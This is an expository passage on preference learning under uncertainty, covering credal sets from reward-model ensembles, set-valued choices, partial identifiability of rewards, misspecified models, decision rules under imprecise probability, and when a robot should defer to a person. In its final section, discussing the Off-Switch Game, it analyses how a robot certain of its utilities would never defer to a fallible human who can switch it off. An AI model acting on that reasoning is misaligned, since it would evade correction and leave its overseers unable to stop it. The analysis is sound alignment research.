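| Intervals in *RewardUQ* | Lower and upper probability for each pair | Credal set in form, with a width set by $\beta$ |

A handful of predictions doesn't meet the strict definition because it isn't convex. When there are only two possible answers, including every value between the lowest and highest predictions makes the set closed and convex, which satisfies the definition. The set may still miss the true rate, as the low coverage of ordinary ensembles showed.

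Treating an ensemble as a set, instead of averaging it, shows the developer when its members disagree. Suppose three members give reply A leads of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 over reply B. The average lead is 1, which gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, the same as if all three had given a lead of 1. Treated as a set, the three members give A chances ranging from 38% to 88%, whereas three leads of 1 would give only 73%. The range shows the developer that an equally credible model ranks the replies the other way, and she can leave the pair out of training or ask people to compare the replies.

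The set is also arbitrary in one way, because its width depends on how many models the developer trains. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.7 with 20, so the second set is 60% wider although the data are the same. An average doesn't have this problem, since extra members only make it steadier. Reinforcement learning also needs one number per reply, so a developer who keeps the set must still reduce it at that stage by some rule, such as taking the minimum.

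### Learning from answers that name several options

All these models fit a single scale of quality, even when they represent uncertainty about the scores on it. A person with competing aims has no such scale, and forcing her to pick one option makes her choices look careless. If she can name every option she hasn't ruled out, a learning algorithm may be able to recover her separate aims.

A choice function is a rule that takes any list of options and returns those a person would keep. With one utility and no ties, it returns one option. With several utilities, it can return more. Benavoli and colleagues give two versions of the rule. In the first, the person keeps every option that no other option beats on all utilities. In the second, the person keeps only the options that come top on at least one utility.

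The two versions agree when there are two options and can differ when there are three. Suppose a warm reply scores 10 for warmth and 0 for exactness, an exact reply scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. Neither of the other replies beats the compromise on both scores, so the first version keeps all three. The second drops the compromise because it is never the best.

Both versions satisfy a consistency condition called path independence. Narrowing down part of a list, then adding the remaining options and choosing again, must give the same result as choosing from the whole list at once. Under the second version, someone who sees only the exact reply and the compromise keeps both. When the warm reply is added, she drops the compromise and keeps the other two, as she would have if she had chosen from the full list.

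Benavoli and colleagues tested whether a learner could recover two utilities from such answers. They represented each option by a number between 1 and 9, and simulated a person who keeps the options that are best on at least one utility. They gave the learner 100 of this person's choices among 60 options and the number of utilities, but not the utilities themselves.

It used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Before she gives any answers, many different curves are possible for each utility. Each answer rules out some pairs of curves. If she kept two options, neither can be better than the other on both utilities. If she rejected an option, then for each utility some option she kept must do at least as well. The average of the remaining curves is the estimate, and their spread measures the remaining uncertainty.

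After 100 choices, the learner had recovered both utilities up to a monotone rescaling, so it had the right order of options on each utility but not the right distances between them. More choices wouldn't fix this, because the answers depend only on which option is higher on each utility. Doubling or cubing all the values of one utility would leave every answer unchanged. Without other information, the learner therefore can't determine how much warmth makes up for a loss of exactness, or add the two utilities into one score. It also can't determine which utility represents warmth, since swapping the two explains the answers equally well.

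This approach separates a person's inability to rank a pair from the learner's uncertainty about her ranking, which an ordinary ensemble mixes together. For a new pair, the learner gives a probability to each of the answers "A", "B" and "both". Probabilities of 5%, 10% and 85% mean that the person very likely can't rank the pair. Probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% mean that she probably can, but they don't indicate which option she prefers. More answers would help in the second case, but in the first they would mostly confirm that she has no ranking.

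The simulated person never made a mistake. With real people, one careless answer could rule out the true curves, so Benavoli and colleagues describe a softer version that allows for errors. For two options it reduces to

$$P(\text{only } A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_1}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{only } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d_1}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

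and the remaining probability goes to "both". As before, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are A's leads on the two utilities and $\sigma$ measures the errors in the person's judgement. With $\sigma = 1$, if A leads by 2 on warmth and trails by 2 on exactness, the person answers "A" 7% of the time, "B" 7% and "both" 86%. If A leads by 2 on each, the figures are 85%, 1% and 14%.

These formulas don't require a Gaussian process. A developer could have a reward model give each reply two scores and use the formulas to train it to make the recorded answers probable, just as she now trains a model with one score using the Bradley–Terry formula. Benavoli and colleagues note that neural networks can represent the utilities. They give no result for language models, where the number of competing aims would be unknown and the options would be whole texts instead of points on a line.

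There is no established case of large-scale language-model training on set-valued preferences, though a developer may have tried it without publishing the results. Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues and *RewardUQ* all trained on pairs with one winner, and Lou and colleagues trained on numerical ratings. According to Benavoli and colleagues, the usual practice for language models is to make the annotator always pick one of the answers. A public test would first need new data, because comparisons with a single winner don't record indecision.

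## Looking for intentions that the model leaves out

If the model omits a motive, every distribution in the credal set omits it too, just as every member of the coin's set omitted the invalid toss. More answers can therefore narrow the set without bringing it closer to the truth.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 comparisons between a warmer reply and a more exact one, and people picked the warmer reply 700 times. Her model includes two motives, warmth and exactness, and she keeps every weighting of them that fits the answers. She hasn't noticed that the warmer reply was also shorter in every pair, and that these people care only about length. For a new pair in which the warmer reply is longer, the weightings she kept give a 67% to 73% chance that the next person picks it, when the true chance is 30%. Ten thousand more answers of the same kind would shrink the range to less than two points without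 reducing the error. Because the weightings give nearly the same predictions, the entropy calculation would also show almost no epistemic uncertainty.

### When several intentions fit the same answers

If the analyst added length to her model, she would find that warmth and length explain the 1,000 answers equally well. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data of a given kind leave more than one value possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for reward functions, which score each possible event by how much a person wants it.

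They treat a source of data as a function $f$, which turns the true reward function $R^*$ into the data that an observer with unlimited time would collect. The observer may end up with any reward function $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. They treat the intended use as another function $g$, such as the behaviour that a system would adopt if it maximised the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*),$$

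so whether it matters depends on the use as well as the data. Suppose the data contain only the order in which a person ranks three replies. One reward function gives them 10, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 4 and 0. A system that has to send the best reply does the same under both. But if it has to choose between sending the middle reply and a gamble that produces the best or the worst with equal chance, the gamble is worth 5 on average, which is less than 6 and more than 4. Unlimited answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model would settle the question, because the rates at which people choose reveal the gaps between the scores. That works only if people's errors really do depend on the gaps in the way the model assumes.

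Some ambiguity is harmless in every environment. In a task with several steps, let $s$ be the situation before an action $a$ and $s'$ the situation after it. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that replacing $R$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

never changes which behaviour is best. Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\Phi$ can be any number attached to each situation, as long as it is zero at the end of the task. Over a whole task the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the system does.

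Other ambiguity matters only once circumstances change. Suppose a writer often adds a joke that amuses half of her readers and annoys the other half. She may value both outcomes at 1, or she may value amusement at 5 and annoyance at −3. The average is 1 either way, so we can't tell which is true by watching her write jokes. If a system then writes on her behalf for an audience where the joke amuses only one reader in five and annoys the rest, the joke is still worth 1 under the first set of values but −1.4 under the second.

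Researchers have often responded to partial identifiability by adding assumptions until only one reward function remains. Skalse and colleagues instead follow Manski's approach to missing answers and describe the whole set of reward functions that fit the data. A developer can then check whether the same action is best under all of them. If it isn't, a different kind of data may help. Fifty pairs in which the warmer reply is the longer one would do more to separate warmth from length than ten thousand more pairs like those already collected. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a finite number of fully observed situations, so a real dataset will leave more reward functions open than the theory does.

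### Telling values from mistakes

Anyone who infers what people want from what they do has to assume something about how people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this assumption can't be derived from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which records what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into choices and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the choices, $p(R)$.

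Suppose a person always picks the warmer reply to a medical question and the more exact reply to a legal one. Each row of the table explains all her choices.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Best reply to a medical question | Best reply to a legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth in medical matters, exactness in legal ones | She picks what she wants most | Warm | Exact |
| Exactness in medical matters, warmth in legal ones | She picks what she wants least | Exact | Warm |
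| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | Either | Either |
| Exactness in both | Well, except that illness frightens her into picking warmth | Exact | Exact |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the kinds of explanation in the top three rows can be given for any behaviour. The bottom row is the sort of explanation a friend might offer. A system that knew every choice she would ever make still couldn't tell which row was true, and the right way to help her depends on which one it is. Acting on the wrong row can cause a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that however a system acts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

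Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not lead us to the bottom row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. The second row reverses both the wants and the way of choosing in the first, which adds almost nothing to the program. Any explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the person's choices, and the top three contain little else, so no explanation can be much shorter than those. The bottom row is probably longer, because a believable account of human error needs a lot of detail. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

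The claim about the bottom row is a conjecture with qualitative support. The rest depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Neither limitation makes simplicity a much better guide to what people want.

People do judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observation. One of these is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people pick better options more often and that their errors are random. This rules out a person who always picks what she wants least. It also rules out the frightened patient, whose error is systematic, so a Bradley–Terry model will record that she values warmth in medical replies.

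If the analyst asks her what she wants, her answer is also behaviour, so the analyst still has to assume that what she says on reflection is a better guide than what she picked. That is often sensible, but what people say on reflection can change too. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some people changed their minds about which answer to a decision problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer.

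### What a stated model of error can recover

Observers can learn a good deal if they have an explicit model of how people err. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed yes-or-no decisions such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises her expected loss treats whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least $c$. If she sees only patients whose condition is certain, every value of $c$ produces the same decisions, so an observer learns nothing about how she weighs the two mistakes. If she sees many patients with chances between 5% and 20%, an observer can estimate $c$ from the chance at which she starts to treat. Halving the error in the estimate takes about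 twice as many decisions.

The method also works for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, provided that the observer knows which rules she might be using and she picks the best of them by her own standards. But the analysis assumes that the observer and the decision maker both know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor with $c = 0.10$ believes that every risk is twice its true value. She will start treating at a true risk of 5%, as an accurate doctor with $c = 0.05$ would. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are accurate will mistake her overestimate of risk for a greater fear of missing a heart attack.

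False beliefs also distort ratings. In a robotics experiment from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the learner knows that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can conclude that she values grasping rather than hovering. In their model, a rating is the sum of the values she places on each feature of the behaviour, weighted by the extent to which she believes each feature is present.

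Some ambiguity can remain. If the evaluator always believes that a firm grasp and a smooth movement go together, a rating of 5 might consist of 5 for the grasp and 0 for the smoothness, or 2 for the grasp and 3 for the smoothness, so the learner can't tell how much each is worth. The ambiguity disappears when her beliefs vary enough across the things she sees. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features an evaluator actually uses, so they look for conditions under which a broader model can replace the true one. The broader model must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. Their suggestion for building such a model from a large AI model is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical. The learner would still draw the wrong conclusions if the evaluator cared about something the broader model can't represent.

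### When no candidate fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot arm a way to notice that none of the objectives it knows explains what a person is doing. Earlier robots treated $\beta$, the reliability of the person in Boltzmann rationality, as fixed. This one estimates $\beta$ and the objective $\theta$ together. After a human input $u$, it updates its beliefs by

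$$P(\theta, \beta \mid u) \;\propto\; P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\,P(\theta, \beta), \qquad P(u \mid \theta,\beta) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)},$$

where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of the input under objective $\theta$. If someone pushes the arm straight towards the table, the objective "stay near the table" together with a high $\beta$ explains the push well. If the push is wasteful under every objective, only a low $\beta$ makes it probable. At $\beta = 0$ the person is acting at random, so the push carries no information about the objective and the robot's beliefs about it don't change. A designer can make the robot stop and ask when $\beta$ is low for every objective, or ignore the correction.

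The researchers tested this with 12 people, who guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The three objectives in the robot's model were to move efficiently, stay near the table and stay away from the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with a high $\beta$ from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an objective the model didn't include, the robot spread its belief over all three objectives with a low $\beta$.

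The method partly failed when the researchers changed the starting position. People again tried to protect their bodies, but some of their movements also kept the cup away from the laptop. From one of those demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The robot made the same error as the analyst who confused warmth with length. Its confidence was correctly low for demonstrations that took a direct path past the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations made it less confident than it had been when people really were avoiding the laptop.

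In a further study, 12 participants pushed the moving arm to correct it on four tasks, using both the new method and an older one that assumed every correction made sense. The researchers chose the true objective for each task, so they could measure how far the robot's final behaviour was from that objective. When the correction concerned something the model included, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). When it concerned something missing from the model, the new method came significantly closer to the true objective (p = 0.001). Survey ratings differed significantly only on the questions about unintended learning, such as whether people had to undo corrections, and not on whether the robot had understood the task. This fits the method's design, which stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but can't teach it the missing objective.

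A low $\beta$ can mean that the model leaves out a person's motive, or that she has a familiar motive but answers carelessly. Repeated questions can help separate these causes. Suppose a person gives the same answer 95% of the time when she sees a pair again, but the best candidate model predicts only 60% of her choices. If her errors are independent, a model with the right motives could predict at least 95%, so most of the gap must come from something the model leaves out or from the way it combines the motives it has. If she repeated only 55% of her answers, 60% might be close to the best that any model could do.

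Bobu and colleagues point out that missing intentions are harder to detect in more flexible models, since a model with many possible objectives will usually contain one that explains a given input fairly well. Their robot chose among weightings of a few features. A reward model built on a large language model can fit far more patterns of preference, so it may take many varied comparisons to find a set that no setting of its parameters can explain.

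### Searching for confident errors

A model that has mistaken length for warmth is confident, so there is no low $\beta$ to serve as a warning. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Ece Kamar and colleagues proposed searching for such errors directly. They use "unknown unknowns" to mean cases that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence, which is narrower than the meaning used here. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats labels a white dog a cat.

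The search assumes that confident errors cluster. It sorts the confident predictions into groups with similar features, asks a person for the true label of a few items, and then checks more items from the groups where errors turn up, while still checking the others occasionally. Suppose a reward model is very confident about 1,000 pairs in ten groups of 100, and is wrong about half of one group and 2% of the rest. Checking 50 pairs at random would find three or four errors on average. Checking five from each group would find at least one error in the bad group 97% of the time, and another 50 checks inside that group would find about 25 more.

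For preferences, one person's vote doesn't show that the model is wrong, so each check needs several judges. The groups also have to be related to the neglected motive. If the analyst groups replies by topic and the neglected motive is length, the errors may be spread evenly over all ten groups, and the search will do no better than chance. A successful search returns a cluster of mistakes, and somebody still has to work out what those pairs have in common.

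### Errors that larger samples keep

While the methods above check the model for errors, Rodemann and colleagues check the data, using a framework that survey statisticians developed to list the sources of error in a survey. Of these errors, only ordinary sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

One source of error is the pool of people that researchers sample. Suppose that half of a system's users resemble the paid raters, of whom 70% prefer reply A, and that only 40% of the other half prefer it. The true share is 55%, so an estimate based on the raters is 15 points too high. With ten answers, the random error is typically about 14 points, which can hide this bias. With 10,000 answers, the random error falls to about half a point, but the estimate is still about 15 points too high. People who decline to take part or skip sensitive questions can cause a similar error. Bounds for missing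 answers can allow for refusals that the researchers record, but not for people who were never in the pool.

A question may also miss what it is supposed to measure. A developer who wants to know which reply helps people will usually ask raters which one they prefer just after they have read both. If the useful reply is the one that makes sense a week later, the answers won't show that, however many raters there are. Rodemann and colleagues add that researchers often can't record things that influence the answers, such as personal circumstances that people keep private. Researchers may then attribute too much to age or sex, which are easy to record.

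AI systems can also change people's preferences. Someone who has spent months reading long, confident replies from these systems may come to see such replies as normal and judge new ones against them. A developer who trains the next system on those judgements is relying on preferences that earlier systems helped to create. Rodemann and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who call the assumption that preferences stay fixed "unrealistic". A large sample accurately measures people's preferences on the day of the survey, but AI systems may already have influenced those preferences.

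These problems are familiar in survey research, and there is little reason to think that preference data are free of them. The paper shows that a large sample doesn't protect against them, but it doesn't estimate how much error any of them causes in a dataset that developers use.

### Aligning with stated principles

Rodemann and colleagues' alternative is prescriptive alignment, which means aligning AI systems with axioms that people accept in advance. Examples include written principles that guide a model's training and the explicit rules used to reward DeepSeek-R1 for correct reasoning. The researchers object mainly to building observed preferences into a system before its release, because the biases then become hard to separate from everything else the system has learned. They accept using human observation after release, when people inspect what a system does and correct it.

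They also want researchers to state the untested assumptions behind statistical corrections for biased data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this part of the case, because it implies that any inference from choices to values relies on some normative assumption.

Their experimental evidence is about decoding, the rule a language model uses to pick each next word from its list of probabilities. They compared two rules, contrastive search and DoubleExp, using GPT2-XL, a 2019 model. They count the metric MAUVE as empirical because it measures how closely the generated text resembles a sample of human writing. They count QText, which combines coherence with low repetition, as prescriptive. The table gives the results for three collections of text.

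| Measure | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (resemblance to human text) | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| QText (coherence and variety) | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| People's judgement of coherence | 66% | 34% |
| People's judgement of fluency | 59% | 41% |

MAUVE favours DoubleExp, while QText and the human judges favour contrastive search. The human preference percentages count each tie as half a vote for each method. With ties counted separately, 48% of judgements favoured contrastive search on coherence, 16% favoured DoubleExp and 36% found them similar. On fluency, 62% found them similar, so the paper's claim that evaluators consistently rejected DoubleExp is too strong.

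The experiment gives only weak support to the proposal. MAUVE measures how closely text resembles what people write, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback uses what people prefer to read. The experiment shows that a good metric can beat imitation of human text, but its deciding evidence was what people preferred to read, the kind of observed preference the paper warns against trusting. It also tested only the choice of a decoding rule for one old model, with no training on preferences.

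A related result in the paper is a better reason for caution. MAUVE requires texts of similar length, so analysts cut them to a set length. The researchers compared contrastive search with an adaptive version of it at five cut-offs on each collection, and the adaptive version scored higher in 12 of 15 comparisons. On the news texts, it scored 1.6 points lower at 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and 7.0 points higher at 96. An analyst who chose the cut-off after seeing these scores could report either method as better.

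Rodemann and colleagues discuss some objections. One is that training on human preferences has worked well in practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for instance, improved on larger models at lower cost. Another is that principles need testing against people's reactions, or they may lose touch with how a system is used. Rodemann and colleagues answer that such tests carry the same biases, and that observation should be a secondary check on the principles. They also consider the opposite complaint, that any alignment with people is a limitation. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without records of human play, became stronger than the version that had studied them. But the rules of Go determine who won, and no such rule determines which reply a frightened patient should get.

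A more basic difficulty is that axioms such as transitivity restrict the form of a person's preferences, not their content. Someone whose choices are perfectly transitive may favour either warmth or exactness. Principles with content, such as "be honest but kind", have to come from people, so the same questions arise about who was asked and what they understood the words to mean. People who agree on both honesty and kindness may still disagree about how the principle applies to the patient.

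### Leaving room for an unnamed possibility

Ordinary probability theory starts from a complete list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 1, so a motive that isn't on the list gets no probability. Economists and philosophers who study unawareness ask how a person should reason when she suspects that her list is incomplete, and how her beliefs should change when she discovers a possibility she had missed.

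The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 called reverse Bayesianism, under which the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion when a new one is discovered. Suppose the analyst gives a 60% probability that warmth explains her data and 40% that length does. Then a rater mentions that she picks replies that admit doubt. If the analyst gives this new explanation 20%, warmth falls to 48% and length to 32%, so warmth is still one and a half times as probable as length. The rule preserves that ratio but doesn't determine how much probability the new explanation should get.

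The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that discovering a new possibility can also change how the old ones compare. If the analyst favoured warmth over length because people had picked some warm replies that were long, and she then learns that all of those replies admitted doubt, she loses her reason for favouring warmth. Warmth should then lose more probability than length. The objection seems right for preference data, where an overlooked motive usually matters because it is correlated with one the analyst had already considered.

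Another approach is to include "something else" in the list of possibilities before any discovery. In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe. In a theory of that kind, the probability of "something else" is the person's own judgement, which her choices reveal. Data can't easily correct it, because updating a belief requires knowing how probable the data would be if the belief were true, and "something else" is too vague to determine that probability.

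When people report their reasons, an analyst can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen. The estimate is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If 200 raters each write down a reason and 12 of the reasons appear only once, the chance that the next rater gives a new one is about 6%. Walley's model with $s = 2$ would allow at most 1%, because it reserves only two imaginary answers for unseen reasons, however many rare ones have turned up. Both figures cover only reasons that this kind of rater notices and is willing to write down. The motives an analyst thinks of herself are an even less representative sample, since she tends to think of what her records contain or what interests her.

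She can still show what an allowance would do to her conclusions. Suppose she gives "something else" a probability of $\varepsilon$ and assumes nothing about how people would choose in that case. If her model predicts that 70% of people will pick a reply, the probability that the next person does so lies between

$$0.7\,(1-\varepsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7\,(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 56% to 76%, and more answers of the same kind won't narrow it. In the example of warmth and length, the true rate was 30%, far outside that range. To include it, the analyst would have needed to set $\varepsilon$ to about 0.57 or more, which few analysts with 1,000 consistent answers would do. It would have been easier to ask some of the raters why they chose as they did.

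## Acting on a set: choose, hold back or ask

A system that acts for someone can choose the option with the highest expected value if it has a single probability distribution. If it has a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges often overlap. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in this case, and the rules sometimes lead to different choices.

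Suppose an assistant can read a request in two ways, A and B. Seven of the ten people who sent it before wanted A, so Walley's model with $s = 2$ gives a chance between 7/12 and 9/12 that this user wants A. Acting on the right reading is worth $1$ to her, and acting on the wrong one is worth $-2$. The assistant can also ask. Suppose for now that asking only hands the task back to her and is worth $-0.1$ because it interrupts her. If $p$ is the chance that she wants A, acting on A has an expected value of $3p - 2$ and acting on B has $1 - 3p$.

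| Option | Value if $p$ = 7/12 | Value if $p$ = 0.7 | Value if $p$ = 9/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Act on B | −0.75 | −1.10 | −1.25 |
| Ask | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With the single estimate of 70%, the assistant should act on A, which is worth 0.1, while asking is worth −0.1. The main rules for sets are as follows, where $E_P(d)$ is the expected value of option $d$ under a distribution $P$ in the credal set.

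- The worst-case rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, chooses the option with the highest value of $\min_P E_P(d)$. Acting on A could be worth as little as −0.25, so the assistant asks.
- Maximality rejects $d$ if some other option $e$ has $E_P(e) > E_P(d)$ for every $P$ in the set. Asking is always better than acting on B, so B is out. Acting on A is better than asking only when $p$ is above 0.63, and the interval contains values on both sides of that, so both options remain.
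- E-admissibility keeps $d$ if it has the highest expected value under at least one $P$ in the set. Here it also leaves acting on A and asking.
- Interval dominance rejects $d$ if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option. It rejects only B as well.

The choice of interval matters at least as much as the choice of rule. With $s = 1$, the interval runs from 7/11 to 8/11, which is all above 0.63, so every rule selects A. With the 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.93, maximality doesn't reject B, because B would be the best option if the chance were 0.35. The ten answers don't determine which interval to use. If 70 of 100 earlier users had wanted A, the interval with $s = 2$ would be 0.69 to 0.71, and every rule would select A.

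### Where the rules differ

Now suppose the chance that the user wants A is between 0.4 and 0.6. The right reply is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The assistant could also send a vague reply that is worth 0.45 whatever she wants.

At every value of $p$, either A or B is worth at least 0.5, so the vague reply is never the best option and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality keeps all three options, because A and B are each worth only 0.4 at one end of the interval, so neither is better than the vague reply throughout. The worst-case rule selects only the vague reply.

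Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility in such cases. If the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the expected value is 0.5 whatever $p$ is, higher than the certain 0.45 from the vague reply. If such mixtures count as options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. The argument is convincing if the user cares only about the average result. A user who would resent an answer chosen by coin toss might reasonably prefer the vague reply, but then the values 1, 0 and 0.45 leave out part of what she cares about.

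Benavoli and colleagues point out that, of the two rules for choosing with several utilities, the one that kept the compromise between a warm reply and an exact one corresponds to maximality, and the one that dropped it to E-admissibility.

Troffaes compares all the rules with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected value | Rules that keep it |
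|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12–2.80 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20–2.88 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28–2.70 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25–2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality, worst case |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93–2.78 | Interval dominance |

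Bet 6 shows the weakness of interval dominance. Bet 1 is better than bet 6 at every chance of heads in the range, but interval dominance keeps both because their ranges of expected value overlap. It doesn't compare the bets' expected values under the same distribution. Comparing intervals around reward scores has the same weakness.

Interval dominance is quicker to compute, though. With 100 options it takes 200 expected-value calculations, compared with 9,900 for maximality. Any option it rejects also fails under maximality and E-admissibility, so Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter. Comparing every pair of options becomes impractical when the options are rankings, because ten replies can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) develops faster procedures for this case.

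Maximality and E-admissibility both always keep the truly best option, as long as the credal set contains the true distribution. They also tend to keep fewer options as the set shrinks. The worst-case rule usually selects one option even in complete ignorance, so its output doesn't show how much the evidence supports the choice. The 2018 review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes E-admissibility as more deeply rooted in the theory of imprecise probability than maximality is. It also cites Teddy Seidenfeld's argument for E-admissibility over the worst-case rule when decisions come in sequence. A system that follows the worst-case rule may pay to avoid information, as the example of the ticket on the screen position showed.

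### When a machine should defer to a person

The assistant example included the penalty for asking but not the benefit of the answer, which usually helps the system decide what to do. If the user always knows what she wants, asking and then acting is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the assistant should act without asking only when it is more than 96.7% sure of A. But people make mistakes, so the value of asking also depends on how reliable the person is.

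"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that can carry out a plan, drop it, or defer to a person, who then lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best by the person's standards, which it has to infer from her behaviour.

Suppose the plan is to act on A, with a 70% chance that it is worth 1 and a 30% chance that it is worth −2. Carrying it out is worth 0.1 on average and dropping it is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who never errs, she stops the plan whenever it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

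$$0.7(1-e) - 2 \times 0.3\,e = 0.7 - 1.3e,$$

which is more than 0.1 as long as she errs less than 46% of the time.

Now suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth exactly 0.1. Deferring is then worth $0.1(1-e)$, which is never more than 0.1. By the robot's calculation, the person can change the outcome only by mistakenly stopping a good plan. The calculation is the same even if the robot's certainty is unfounded.

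A credal set can also justify deferring. If the chance of A is between 7/12 and 9/12 and the person errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth between 0.3 and 0.5. Deferring is better than carrying out the plan at every probability in the interval, so even maximality, which had allowed both acting and asking, now rules out acting without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a robot that learns from records of the person's choices. Their robot compares the plan with the status quo. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate her utilities, and her mistakes follow the forced-choice formula with error size $\sigma$.

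| | The person never errs | The person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is certain of her utilities | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never the best choice |
| The robot is uncertain | Deferring is always at least as good as any alternative | It depends on the amounts of uncertainty and error |

The first entry in the second row follows because the robot gets the better of the two outcomes in every case when an infallible person decides. The average of those better outcomes is at least as high as the better of the two outcomes' averages.

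For the last entry, let $m$ be the plan's average lead over the status quo in the robot's beliefs, and $q$ the standard deviation of that lead. Relative to the status quo, carrying out the plan is worth $m$. The formula of Benavoli and colleagues for deferring simplifies to

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) + \frac{q^2}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{q^2 + 2\sigma^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function, as before. Take $m = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If $q = 1$, deferring is worth 0.28, so the robot defers. If $q = 0.1$, deferring is worth only 0.06 and the robot goes ahead. The switch comes at a $q$ of about 0.42. If the plan's average lead is 2 instead, a robot with $q = 1$ goes ahead, because deferring is worth 1.87. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient.

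Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function and gave the robot 30 noisy choices to learn from. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function, as ordinary neural-network training does, never deferred. Three robots that kept a distribution over utility functions did defer, and they differed little even though their approximations varied in quality. The theorem already implied the first result. The second is more useful because it suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty is good enough. But the simulated people made exactly the kind of errors that the robots assumed, and real people may not.

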